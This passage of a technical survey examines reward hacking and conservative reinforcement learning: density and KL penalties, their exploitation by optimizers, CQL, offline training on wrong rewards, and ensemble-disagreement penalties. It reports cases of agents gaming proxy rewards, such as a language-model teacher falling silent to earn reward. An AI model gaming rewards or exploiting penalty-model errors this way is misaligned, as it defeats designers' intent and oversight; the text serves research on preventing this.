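The motionless hopper points to a problem with using density to measure normality. In the invented highway merge, where the reference policy spends 90% of its time in free flow, the penalty $-\log p$ is 0.11 there, 2.41 in slow merging and 4.61 on the blocked ramp. A policy that is always in free flow incurs a penalty of 0.11 per step, less than the reference policy's average of 0.36, so the penalty discourages slow merging even though it is ordinary.

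The KL divergence doesn't do this, because it has a second term:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[-\log \mu_{\text{ref}}] - H(\mu_\pi)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the trained policy's occupancy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its time across states. The first term alone is smallest when the policy stays in the most common state forever. The entropy term exactly offsets this preference, so the total is zero when the policy matches the reference and positive otherwise.

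The difference becomes extreme in many dimensions. For example, a Gaussian with 100 independent coordinates, each with mean zero and variance one, has its highest density at the origin. But the squared distance of a sample from the origin is a sum of 100 terms that average one each, so nearly all samples lie about 10 units out. Fewer than one in ten trillion fall within 5 units, so the reference almost never enters the region around its point of highest density.

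Suppose a policy keeps its states near the origin, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. Their average log density is 49.5 nats higher than that of reference samples, even though the policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 181 nats. A log-density penalty therefore strongly rewards the policy for moving out of the typical region toward the density peak. A density threshold gives the policy no incentive to do this, but doesn't penalize it either.

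Chang and colleagues found a mild form of this problem in driving, where rewarding likely actions made the cars' behavior less varied, but a KL penalty did not.

Seeking high density can still be useful. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built agents that alternate between fitting a density model to their experience and seeking more predictable experience. In environments full of disturbances, these agents learned to play Tetris and Doom and to keep a humanoid from falling, with no task reward. Such environments become disordered unless the agent acts, so keeping them predictable takes skill. An agent meant to drive on a highway, however, might get the most predictable experience by leaving the car parked.

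### Density models that prefer foreign data

So far the density has been exact, but a learned density can be badly wrong far from the data. Sometimes it is too high there, which makes the penalty too small. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018) trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and scored it on photographs of house numbers. The score is in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

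| Images scored by the model trained on animals and vehicles | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Its own training images | 3.386 |
| New images of animals and vehicles | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |

Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of about one bit per dimension comes to about 3,000 bits per image. The model assigns a typical house number a higher probability than its own training photographs, by a factor with roughly 900 digits. The whole distribution of scores is shifted, so outliers don't explain the result. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same with two other kinds of density model, and with clothing and handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher probability to animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

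"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" traces the effect, for a simplified class of these models, to the means and variances of the two sets of images. As with the 100-dimensional Gaussian, data with less spread can sit nearer the peak than the training data do. The errors may be much smaller for a robot whose state has 10 to 20 numbers, as is often the case, than for these images, which have 3,072 numbers each. That reason doesn't apply to an agent that learns from camera images.

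Better density models might seem to be the answer. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even an exact density isn't enough, because density depends on the coordinates that describe a state. If $z = f(x)$ is another description containing the same information, then

$$p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

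Changing the variable used to record a state can stretch some regions, which lowers their density, and squeeze others, which raises it. Suppose a car's speed has a density of 0.10 per m/s at 25 m/s, which is normal, and 0.004 per m/s at 0.5 m/s, which is rare. A threshold between these densities flags the slow car. If the engineer records kinetic energy per kilogram instead of speed, this divides each density by the speed. The normal car now has a density of 0.004 and the slow car 0.008, so the slow car counts as more typical even though the traffic is the same.

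Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any density ranking of states. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. People don't choose coordinates to defeat a detector, but they rarely justify their choice. Distances also depend on the coordinates. A stopped car differs by only 2 m/s from one merging at walking pace, and whether that counts as far depends on the units of the other state variables.

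The ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. In ordinary anomaly detection, using a ratio requires guessing how the anomalies are distributed, which Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge as a drawback. A penalty on a policy doesn't require this guess, because the second distribution is the policy's own occupancy, which the designer can sample from.

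### How well density detects real faults

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. It measures how often a detector scores a faulty step above a normal step from the same point in the episode, where guessing gives 0.5. A *kernel density estimate*, which places a small bump of probability on each recorded point and adds the bumps up, came third with an average of 0.730. The best detector, which predicts the next state from the current state and action and then checks the prediction, averaged 0.874.

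The density estimate did best when the fault moved the lander into different states. It scored 0.997 when the readings jumped to a new range and 0.919 when an engine command stuck. When the sensors reported old readings, every reading was familiar, and no detector exceeded 0.697. These results suit an occupancy penalty, which depends on where the agent goes rather than on whether its sensors work.

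Despite the good ranking, the scores worked poorly as an alarm. For the stuck engine, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps also flagged 51% of the normal ones. A penalty applied at that threshold would fall on about half of the agent's normal steps. These results come from one environment and one trained policy.

### How optimization finds the errors

In the lunar lander tests the policy was fixed, so the states it visited did not depend on the detectors' mistakes. During training they do, because optimization favors states with high reward and low penalty, and the penalty can be low either because a state is familiar or because the model wrongly scores it as familiar.

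Suppose a million states are equally rewarding and equally rare under the reference policy, and the model estimates each log density with independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 1 nat. The estimates are right on average, and for a state picked at random the density is usually off by a factor of less than three. But the optimizer picks the state with the smallest penalty, which is the one whose density the model overestimates most. The largest of a million such errors averages 4.86 nats, so the model overstates the density of the chosen state by a factor of about 130.

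| Number of foreign states | Largest error (standard deviation 1 nat) | Density overstated by a factor of | Same, if the standard deviation is 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 nats | 26 | 650 |
| 1 million | 4.9 nats | 130 | 17,000 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 nats | 440 | 200,000 |

Having a thousand times more states adds only a nat or two to the model's largest overestimate of log density, but doubling the spread of the errors squares the factor by which it overestimates density. Accuracy far from the data therefore matters more than the size of the state space, but the model has nothing to learn from there. More reference data doesn't help much if the reference policy never visits those states.

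Suppose the penalty applies only below a threshold, and all million states truly lie 4 nats below it. A correct model would give each state nearly the full penalty, but a model with errors of 1 nat would place about 32 of them above the threshold, where they receive no penalty.

In practice, neighboring states share errors, so a million states may amount to only a few thousand independent draws. This lowers the largest error but also makes it easier to exploit, since the policy can drift into a whole region that the model underpenalizes and stay there. The policy can also find only the errors in states that its own exploration reaches.

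A density model's detection score can be a poor guide to how well its penalty works. In the medical test of Tumay and colleagues, all five density models did fairly well at separating patient records from copies with added noise. During training, however, the penalties from two of them, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model, stayed at zero, and the resulting policies kept patients less stable. The cause may have been poorly placed thresholds, not exploitation by the policy. On the hopper, the model that was worst at detection gave one of the best penalties, possibly because its penalty was close to the maximum everywhere.

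Tumay and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for density errors. The true return is at least the penalized return minus several error terms, one of which is $\lambda\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in log density over all states and actions. They acknowledge that no one can verify a value for $\epsilon$, since the true density is unknown. The guarantee is also useful only if $\epsilon$ is small, because at $\epsilon = 1$ nat this term equals the largest total penalty any policy could incur. The table suggests that the largest error will be several times the typical one.

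A policy can keep exploiting an error in a frozen density model because the model's estimate for a given state never changes. Continued training on the policy's new states can correct a discriminator's errors, though an undertrained discriminator also has gaps. Averaging several density models reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share.

### Close to a model of the trusted policy

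A different kind of error arises when the reference is itself a learned imitation. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers three policies: a trusted policy, a model that has learned to predict it, and a new policy. A KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the model, but the designer wants it to be close to the trusted policy. Training ensures that the model covers what the trusted policy does, but the model may also allow things the trusted policy never does.

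KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so a policy can have a small divergence from a model that closely fits the trusted driver and still have an infinite divergence from the driver. Suppose the trusted driver never stops on the ramp, the model gives stopping a probability of 1%, and the new policy stops 1% of the time. The trusted driver's divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats, so the model appears to fit very well. The new policy's divergence is zero from the model but infinite from the trusted driver.

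Cohen and colleagues work with sequences of actions and observations, and their penalty compares action probabilities over the agent's whole remaining lifetime, but this example applies unchanged to states. If the reference policy never blocks the ramp but a smooth density model gives a blocked ramp 1% probability, a policy that blocks it 45% of the time has a KL divergence of about 1.39 nats from the model, as in the earlier table. The same policy's divergence from the reference policy is infinite.

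Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the trusted behavior and gives more weight to shorter ones. After any unprecedented event that a short program can describe, some policy earns close to the maximum reward while staying within a small KL divergence of the imitator. The limit on the divergence depends on the lengths of the descriptions of the event and the reward, and on the target level of reward. It doesn't depend on how safely the trusted people behaved or how long the agent acts.

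The proof pairs each explanation of the trusted behavior with a twin that makes the same predictions until the event and predicts reward-maximizing actions from then on. Both fit the data equally well because the event isn't in the data. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the weight. The total penalty for a policy that behaves like the twin is therefore at most about 14 nats over all steps. A short hand-written reward makes the problem worse because it keeps the twin's program short.

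As data accumulates, an event stops being new only once it has occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also show that limiting total variation distance is worse than limiting KL divergence, because only reward-maximizing actions then become more likely, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself.

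The ideal imitator is uncomputable, so the experiment tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a chat, with Mixtral as both the student and the reference policy, and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a divergence budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added almost none. An automated judge preferred the untrained model's teaching in 89% of comparisons.

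With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less often but still used most of the budget on silence. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behavior that the model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often, so the agent was probably further from human behavior than from the model of it. The experiment supports the claim that imitators leave room for simple, inhuman behavior. The theorem also relies on the behavior being simple because it maximizes reward, which the experiment doesn't show.

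Their proposed remedy is a reference that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted policy assigns, rather than the average. Suppose three models give stopping on the ramp probabilities of 0, 1% and 2%, and give merging the rest. Stopping gets 0 and merging gets 98%. The remaining 2% is the probability of asking a person for help. As long as the plausible models include the true one, no action gets a higher probability than the trusted policy gives it. Any policy within a KL limit of this pessimistic reference is then within the same limit of the trusted policy.

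The set of plausible models can be wide enough to include the true one with any desired confidence, but a wider set means more requests for help. The requests become rare over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend using an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the plausible explanations.

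## Conservative learning from a fixed dataset

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed set of records and never acts during training. Each record lists a state, the action someone took there, the reward and the next state. Tumay and colleagues and Wanjari added their density penalties to offline methods. Most offline methods already discourage the agent from leaving its data. This sometimes works so well that the agent behaves sensibly even when every recorded reward is wrong.

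### Why untried actions look good

Many offline methods learn a *Q-function*, in which $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Training repeatedly moves each estimate toward a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from a record, but the maximum runs over every action available in $s'$, including actions that nobody took there. If the network overestimates the value of one of those actions by 100, the maximum may pick it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the update then passes an error of 99 back to the previous state, and about 90 remains ten steps back.

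An agent that can act would try an overrated action, get less reward than expected and lower its estimate of that action's value. Upadhyay (2026) points out in *UNIQ* that an offline agent cannot correct itself this way, so its errors can grow from one update to the next. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means assigning low value to whatever the data do not cover.

### Conservative Q-Learning

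Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build pessimism into the training of the Q-function. Their method, CQL, chooses $Q$ to minimize

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{data}}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big]$$

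The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it lowers the highest action values in each recorded state, whether or not those actions are in the records. The second term has a minus sign, so minimizing the whole expression raises the values of recorded actions. The last term is the ordinary error in fitting the target. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this term keeps the values of recorded actions close to the target, so minimizing the expression mainly lowers the values of actions that aren't in the records. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism.

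A simpler version of the objective replaces the smooth maximum with the average of $Q$ over the current policy's actions. If the Q-function is a plain table of numbers, setting the derivative to zero shows how far each update lowers a value below its target:

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

The fraction is a density ratio for actions. Suppose drivers in the records stop on the ramp 1% of the time and the policy stops 45% of the time. The update lowers the value of stopping by $44\alpha$ and raises the value of merging by about $0.44\alpha$. Averaged over the policy's actions, it lowers the value by $19.6\alpha$, where 19.6 is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's action probabilities from those in the records. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the gap in the same way.

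Kumar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy maximizes its average reward on the recorded transitions minus $\alpha$ times the average of this divergence over the states it visits. A method designed to correct value estimates therefore also applies a chi-squared penalty. Because the penalty compares actions, Laidlaw and colleagues' objection to action penalties applies to it. Training evaluates actions only in recorded states, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the finished policy may still drift into other states when it runs.

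CQL works well when the dataset mixes good and bad behavior. On a simulated two-legged walker, with data partly from an expert and partly from random actions, it scored 91.1 on a scale where an expert gets 100, while the best earlier method scored 2.7. The evaluation used the same reward as training, so it didn't test how CQL performs when that reward is flawed.

### Pessimism about small samples

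Another form of pessimism counts records. If the data contain action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n(s,a)$ times, the agent subtracts a penalty proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

The penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ because the error of an average over $n$ samples shrinks at that rate. Going from one record to 100 cuts the penalty by a factor of 10, and going from one to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of 100. If the constant multiplying the penalty is large enough, the learned values are lower bounds on the true ones with high probability.

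This is the right behavior for sampling error, but an error in the reward formula does not shrink as records accumulate. Suppose the highway logs show a blocked ramp 10,000 times. The agent can then accurately predict how fast traffic moves when the ramp is blocked, so its penalty for going there is tiny. But average speed is still a bad measure of what the designer wants there. The penalty CQL needs also shrinks with more data. Kumar and colleagues note that with unlimited data, an extremely small $\alpha$ is enough for their lower bound.

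Offline methods arose to address errors in value estimates, and their standard guarantees assume that the reward recorded in the dataset is the true one. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead, by training a reward model to give cautious scores. That approach suits a reward learned from human judgments, but not a hand-written formula, which gives a definite number in every state and has no training data to be cautious about.

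### Training on rewards that are wrong everywhere

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the reward matters by replacing it. They trained about 16,000 agents in all, using the original records and three altered copies. They set every reward to zero in one copy, drew each reward at random between 0 and 1 in another, and reversed the sign of the true reward in the third.

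The experiments used five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and CQL and IQL are popular in practice. The decision transformer imitates recorded behavior that led to a requested return, without explicitly maximizing anything. The tasks included three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running robot. The hopper's true reward is itself a short formula that gives one point for each step without falling, adds the forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for effort. Reversing its sign penalizes the hopper for staying up and moving forward.

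The table gives average scores for ATAC over 10 training runs. "Cloning" means copying the recorded actions without any reward.

| Robot and source of the records | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 53.3 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 26.7 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, one mediocre policy | 68.1 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
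| Walker, many policies | 19.3 | 80.2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Runner, one mediocre policy | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Runner, mediocre policy and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Runner, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

In the first row, all three wrong rewards beat both cloning and the true reward. With the negated reward, the hopper stayed up for an average of 998 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 457 for the policy that generated the records. In six of the seven rows, the negated reward scored no more than about one point below cloning, and often far above it. The exception is the runner with mixed records, where it scored 27 points below cloning.

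The other algorithms varied. PSPI behaved much like ATAC. The decision transformer hardly responded to the reward at all, scoring between 62 and 64 on the first hopper dataset whichever reward it received. CQL appeared to fail badly on the mediocre walker's records, falling from 81.4 with the true reward to between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones. However, the reward probably wasn't responsible. Li and colleagues had removed all falls from the hopper and walker records before training on wrong rewards, and when they removed the falls but kept the true reward, CQL scored only 2.1. (For the same reason, the true-reward column in the table uses records without falls.)

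The falls were removed from the data because a fall ends the recording, and many algorithms treat such an ending as a state the robot can stay in forever. These algorithms would then treat falling over as a way of staying within the data.

These scores are also somewhat optimistic. For ATAC, PSPI, CQL and IQL, Li and colleagues tried up to four pessimism settings for each dataset and reward, and kept the one with the best true score. A designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't do this. The experiment shows that good behavior is possible with a wrong reward, but a designer might not find the settings that produce it.

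Li and colleagues saw similar results on 15 tasks in which a robot arm manipulates objects. The records for each task came from a scripted controller, mostly with random noise added to its actions. On a peg-insertion task, cloning succeeded 58% of the time, ATAC with the true reward 82%, and ATAC with wrong rewards between 83% and 92%. The pattern did not hold on a drawer-opening task, where cloning succeeded 88% of the time, ATAC with the true reward 72%, and ATAC with zero reward only 35%.

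### Why staying within the data can be enough

A small grid world shows how this happens. The true reward is +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. The records come from a poor policy that sometimes touches lava and often fails to reach the key. Recording stops as soon as the agent touches lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. Li and colleagues trained an agent that uses the count-based penalty and starts from the lowest possible values. It learned the same policy with zero, random and negated rewards and reached the key, while cloning failed.

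The agent avoids lava because the records end there. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the agent assumes −1 for every step that the records don't cover. Under the negated reward, touching lava at step 5 earns +1, but the remaining 15 steps count as −15, for a total of −14. Reaching the key leaves no steps uncovered and totals −1, so the agent does better by choosing the key even though the reward favors lava.

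Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*. Formally, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_\pi(s,a) = 0 \ \text{ wherever the data contain no } (s,a)$$

The proof considers all the rewards that agree with the formula on the data but may be very low elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm has to do well under all of them, including one that subtracts a large amount from the formula outside the data. A policy that leaves the data scores very poorly under that reward. The result covers ATAC, PSPI, MOPO and MOReL, but not CQL. MOPO and MOReL train on a simulator learned from the data.

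The constraint takes future states into account, like the Lyapunov density models of Kang and colleagues. A cloned policy instead chooses familiar actions one at a time and may end up in a state that the dataset does not cover.

Staying within the data produces good behavior only if the data rule out bad behavior. Li and colleagues call data *positively biased* for a set of rewards if nearly optimizing any reward in the set, while staying within the data, always yields a policy that is close to optimal under the true reward. They also assume that the data cover everything the best policy would do.

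Data can be positively biased in several ways. If an optimal policy generated all the data, an agent can stay within the data only by following that policy, which explains the last row of the table. If recording stops when something goes wrong, the longest recordings are the best ones, and an agent that avoids the ends of recordings also avoids failures. This explains the results for the hopper and, to a lesser extent, the walker. The arm tasks also depend on differences in recording length. Li and colleagues changed the simulator so that success ended a recording and counted as a lasting state, while a failed attempt was cut off after 500 steps. Without that change, every recording would have had the same length, and the data would generally not have been positively biased.

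### Good data or a good reward

Li and colleagues describe offline learning as *doubly robust* because it can find a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is right or the data are positively biased. Ordinary trial-and-error learning lacks this property because the agent can reach any state that a wrong reward scores highly.

Conversely, more varied data make the agent more sensitive to a wrong reward. In the first two rows of the table, records from many policies raised the hopper's score with the true reward from 88.1 to 99.4, because they contained better movements to choose from. But they also contained more ways to stay up without moving forward well, and the score with the negated reward fell from 91.5 to 48.1. Researchers' usual advice to collect data that are as varied as possible may therefore be wrong for a designer who doubts her reward formula.

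The runner shows what happens without a positive bias. All its recordings last 1,000 steps, so none shows the agent what to avoid by ending early. When the recordings mixed an expert with a mediocre policy, training on the negated reward led to a score of 41.0, well below the recordings' average of 64.4. This is reward hacking by the definition used here, since the agent did worse than the behavior that supplied its data. Its score was almost the same as the mediocre policy's average of 40.7. The constraint kept the agent within the recorded behavior, but the negated reward steered it toward the worst of that behavior.

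For the highway merge, the constraint is weaker than the occupancy penalties discussed earlier. If the logs contain blocked ramps 1% of the time, a blocked ramp is within the support, and the constraint allows a policy to block the ramp permanently. A chi-squared penalty on occupancy would give that policy a divergence of 99. The count-based penalty does little to discourage this policy if the logs are large.

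Deleting the bad records can restore the protection. Li and colleagues removed every record of unsafe behavior from 16 datasets of simulated robots and cars, then trained ATAC as usual. It stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, while the best specialized method for each task did so on seven. But on four tasks that involved driving in circles, ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of about three to six. A designer has to recognize bad states to delete the records of them, but spotting a blocked ramp in existing logs is easier than imagining it in advance.

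Deleting records won't help if the data as a whole are biased against the behavior the user wants. Li and colleagues warn that this can happen, and that even the right reward may not produce that behavior when it does. They add that offline learning can reproduce social biases in the data, and that changing the reward may not correct them.

### Wrong rewards as a test

Suppose a designer trains an agent offline on her hand-written reward and the agent behaves well. The reward may not be the reason. She can check by retraining on the same data with the rewards set to zero, then randomized, then negated. If the policy hardly changes, the behavior came from the data and the pessimism, so it isn't evidence that her reward is right.

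The same problem affects published benchmarks. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that on many standard datasets, replacing all the rewards with zero or a constant worked as well as using the true rewards, or better. The reward mattered when the data were highly varied or came from several tasks. In one example, the dataset contained a simulated robot's trips between random points in a maze, and people taught the robot to circle the maze counterclockwise by comparing short clips. No recorded trip made a full circle, so the behavior depended on the learned reward.

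Researchers can also use wrong rewards to screen datasets. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses Li and colleagues' three wrong rewards to check that each dataset distinguishes good rewards from bad ones.

Li and colleagues also turn the test into a measure of how positively biased a dataset is:

$$\frac{J^*}{\max(J^* - J_{\text{worst}},\ 0)}$$

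Here $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible true return, and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest true return among the agents trained on the three wrong rewards. If the best score is 100, the measure is about 12 for the first hopper dataset in the table and about 1.7 for the runner's mixed dataset. The measure is infinite if even the worst of the three agents matches the best possible return.

A designer can't compute this number because it requires the true reward. She can still compare how often the policies visit each state, using the same occupancy measures and divergences that a penalty would use. This comparison is stricter, since two policies can get the same score in different ways.

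If negating the reward changes the learned policy, the formula matters, but it may still be wrong. Suppose the highway records contain only free flow and slow merging. Training on average speed leads to free flow, and training on the negated reward leads to slow merging. The formula is sound for these records. If the records also contain blocked ramps, the formula is at fault, because training on average speed leads to a blocked ramp. The negated reward still leads to slow merging. The policies differ in both cases, so the designer has to look at what the policy does to tell whether the formula is sound.

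The outcome also depends on how strong the pessimism is, because a strong enough penalty makes any reward irrelevant. No single strength works everywhere, even when the reward is right. In tests by Upadhyay, a pessimism setting that scored 77.4 on a walker scored 13.7 on a hopper with varied records, while turning the pessimism term off gave 82.5 on the walker and 58.1 on the hopper. Each score comes from a single training run. A designer running the wrong-reward test should therefore use the same pessimism setting for all the rewards, instead of tuning it for each one as Li and colleagues did.

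The usual problem with a hand-written reward is that it is right in most recorded situations and wrong in a few. Tests with zero or negated rewards also don't reproduce this problem. The heart-pump test by Tumay and colleagues comes closer because its reward left out one of the clinicians' goals, and staying near the data did not reliably make up for the omission.

### When the agent starts acting again

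Developers often train an agent offline first and then let it learn by acting. The protection that the fixed dataset provided can disappear at that point. Once the agent has blocked the ramp a few times, its data include blocked ramps. A count-based penalty shrinks with each visit to that state, and the average-speed reward then favors blocking the ramp again.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative offline training can even worsen reward hacking in the online training that follows. They trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model offline on pairs of better and worse responses, using direct preference optimization, whose coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. They then trained each version online against the average score of three smaller reward models, and measured true performance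 as the share of grade-school math problems answered correctly.

The measure of hacking is the proxy reward divided by its starting value, minus the true reward divided by its starting value. The damage score sums this gap over online training, counting only the times when it is positive.

| $\beta$ in offline training | Damage score | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
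| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage score rises with $\beta$, though one would expect it to fall if a conservative start kept the model where the reward models are accurate. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes the model's responses less varied, which moves them into regions where the reward models disagree and online training can exploit the reward models' errors.

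The paper's measurements give this explanation little support. The variety of the responses, measured as entropy, was nearly the same at all three levels (0.81 to 0.82). The most conservative model's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the others, and its entropy rose a little during online training. The mathematical argument is also flawed, because the paper states that entropy falls as $\beta$ increases, but the derivation in its appendix shows that it rises.

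The damage score is also hard to interpret. The gap was negative most of the time. In the least conservative run it fell as low as −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero, which would have left only a tiny constant, about 0.00000012, in the denominator. Dividing an accuracy of 36% by that constant gives 3 million. Any later batch with a correct answer would then have made the gap very negative and added nothing to the damage score, so the least conservative model may look safer than it was. The score also doesn't show whether accuracy fell below its starting level.

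In addition, $\beta$ controls the penalty's strength during online training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the offline stage. Three unrelated numbers would be in rising order one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three levels and one family of models, and call for a broader study.

Even if the result in *Pessimism's Paradox* holds up, it concerns a language model exploiting reward models that were trained on general chat data and then used to score math answers. A hand-written reward has different errors, and an agent that moves through many states can reach them in different ways. The result is a reason to keep checking a conservative policy after online training begins, but it doesn't show that conservative training makes a hand-written reward easier to exploit.

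## Ensemble disagreement as a penalty

A count-based penalty needs to know how often the data contain a state. That is easy in a small grid, but exact positions and speeds almost never repeat, so on a highway nearly every count would be zero or one. A common substitute is an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same reference data. Its members start from different random weights and see the records in different orders. Where records are plentiful, the data push all the members toward the same prediction. Where there are none, each prediction depends mostly on accidents of training, so the predictions tend to spread out. The designer subtracts this spread, $u$, from the reward:

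$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

### Four models of a highway

Suppose the reward is the average speed of traffic, and four networks predict that speed a few seconds ahead. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of the four predictions, and $\lambda$ is 3. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Four predictions (m/s) | Spread | Penalized reward | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
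| Free flow, many records | 24.9, 25.0, 25.0, 25.1 | 0.07 | 24.8 | 25 |
| Blocked ramp, no records | 23, 28, 31, 34 | 4.06 | 16.8 | 28 |
| Blocked ramp, many records | 27.9, 28.0, 28.0, 28.1 | 0.07 | 27.8 | 28 |
| Very short gaps between cars, no records | 31.9, 32.0, 32.0, 32.1 | 0.07 | 31.8 | 12 |

If the logs contain no blocked ramps, the penalty works as intended. The average prediction for a blocked ramp is then 29 m/s, faster than free flow, but the penalty more than cancels this advantage. If the logs contain many blocked ramps, the models predict them well and the penalty almost disappears. It also almost disappears for the very short gaps, although all four predictions there are 20 m/s too high.

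### Disagreement about what happens next

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) fits a simulator to a fixed set of records, trains an agent in it, and penalizes the agent where the simulator may be wrong. A policy's simulated return differs from its real return only because the simulator sometimes sends it to the wrong next state. Let $G(s,a)$ be the resulting error in the value of the next state. The gap between the two returns is exactly the average of $\gamma G$ over the states the policy visits in the simulator.

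Nobody can compute $G$, but a bound on the simulator's error also bounds $G$. Let $u(s,a)$ be at least the largest error the simulator makes in the average of any quantity that lies between −1 and 1. If rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size, then

$$J(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\mu_\pi}\big[R(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\hat\mu_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure in the simulator. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error of 0.01 costs almost as much as the best possible reward for a step. Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy with the highest penalized return has a real return at least as high as any other policy's, minus $2\lambda$ times that other policy's average $u$. The records come from a policy whose states the simulator should know well, so the trained policy should do about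 as well as that policy or better.

In practice, $u$ has to be a guess. Each network in MOPO's ensemble outputs a predicted next state and a standard deviation for it, and the penalty is the largest standard deviation that any member outputs. The members could predict different states and all output small standard deviations, so this penalty doesn't measure disagreement. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate has no theoretical guarantee. They also tried penalizing disagreement itself, using the largest distance between one member's prediction and the average prediction. The table gives average returns.

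| Penalty | Runner, varied records | Walker, varied records | Runner, rewarded for jumping | Four-legged robot, rewarded for running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Simulator's actual error | 6,984 | not tested | 3,819 | not tested |

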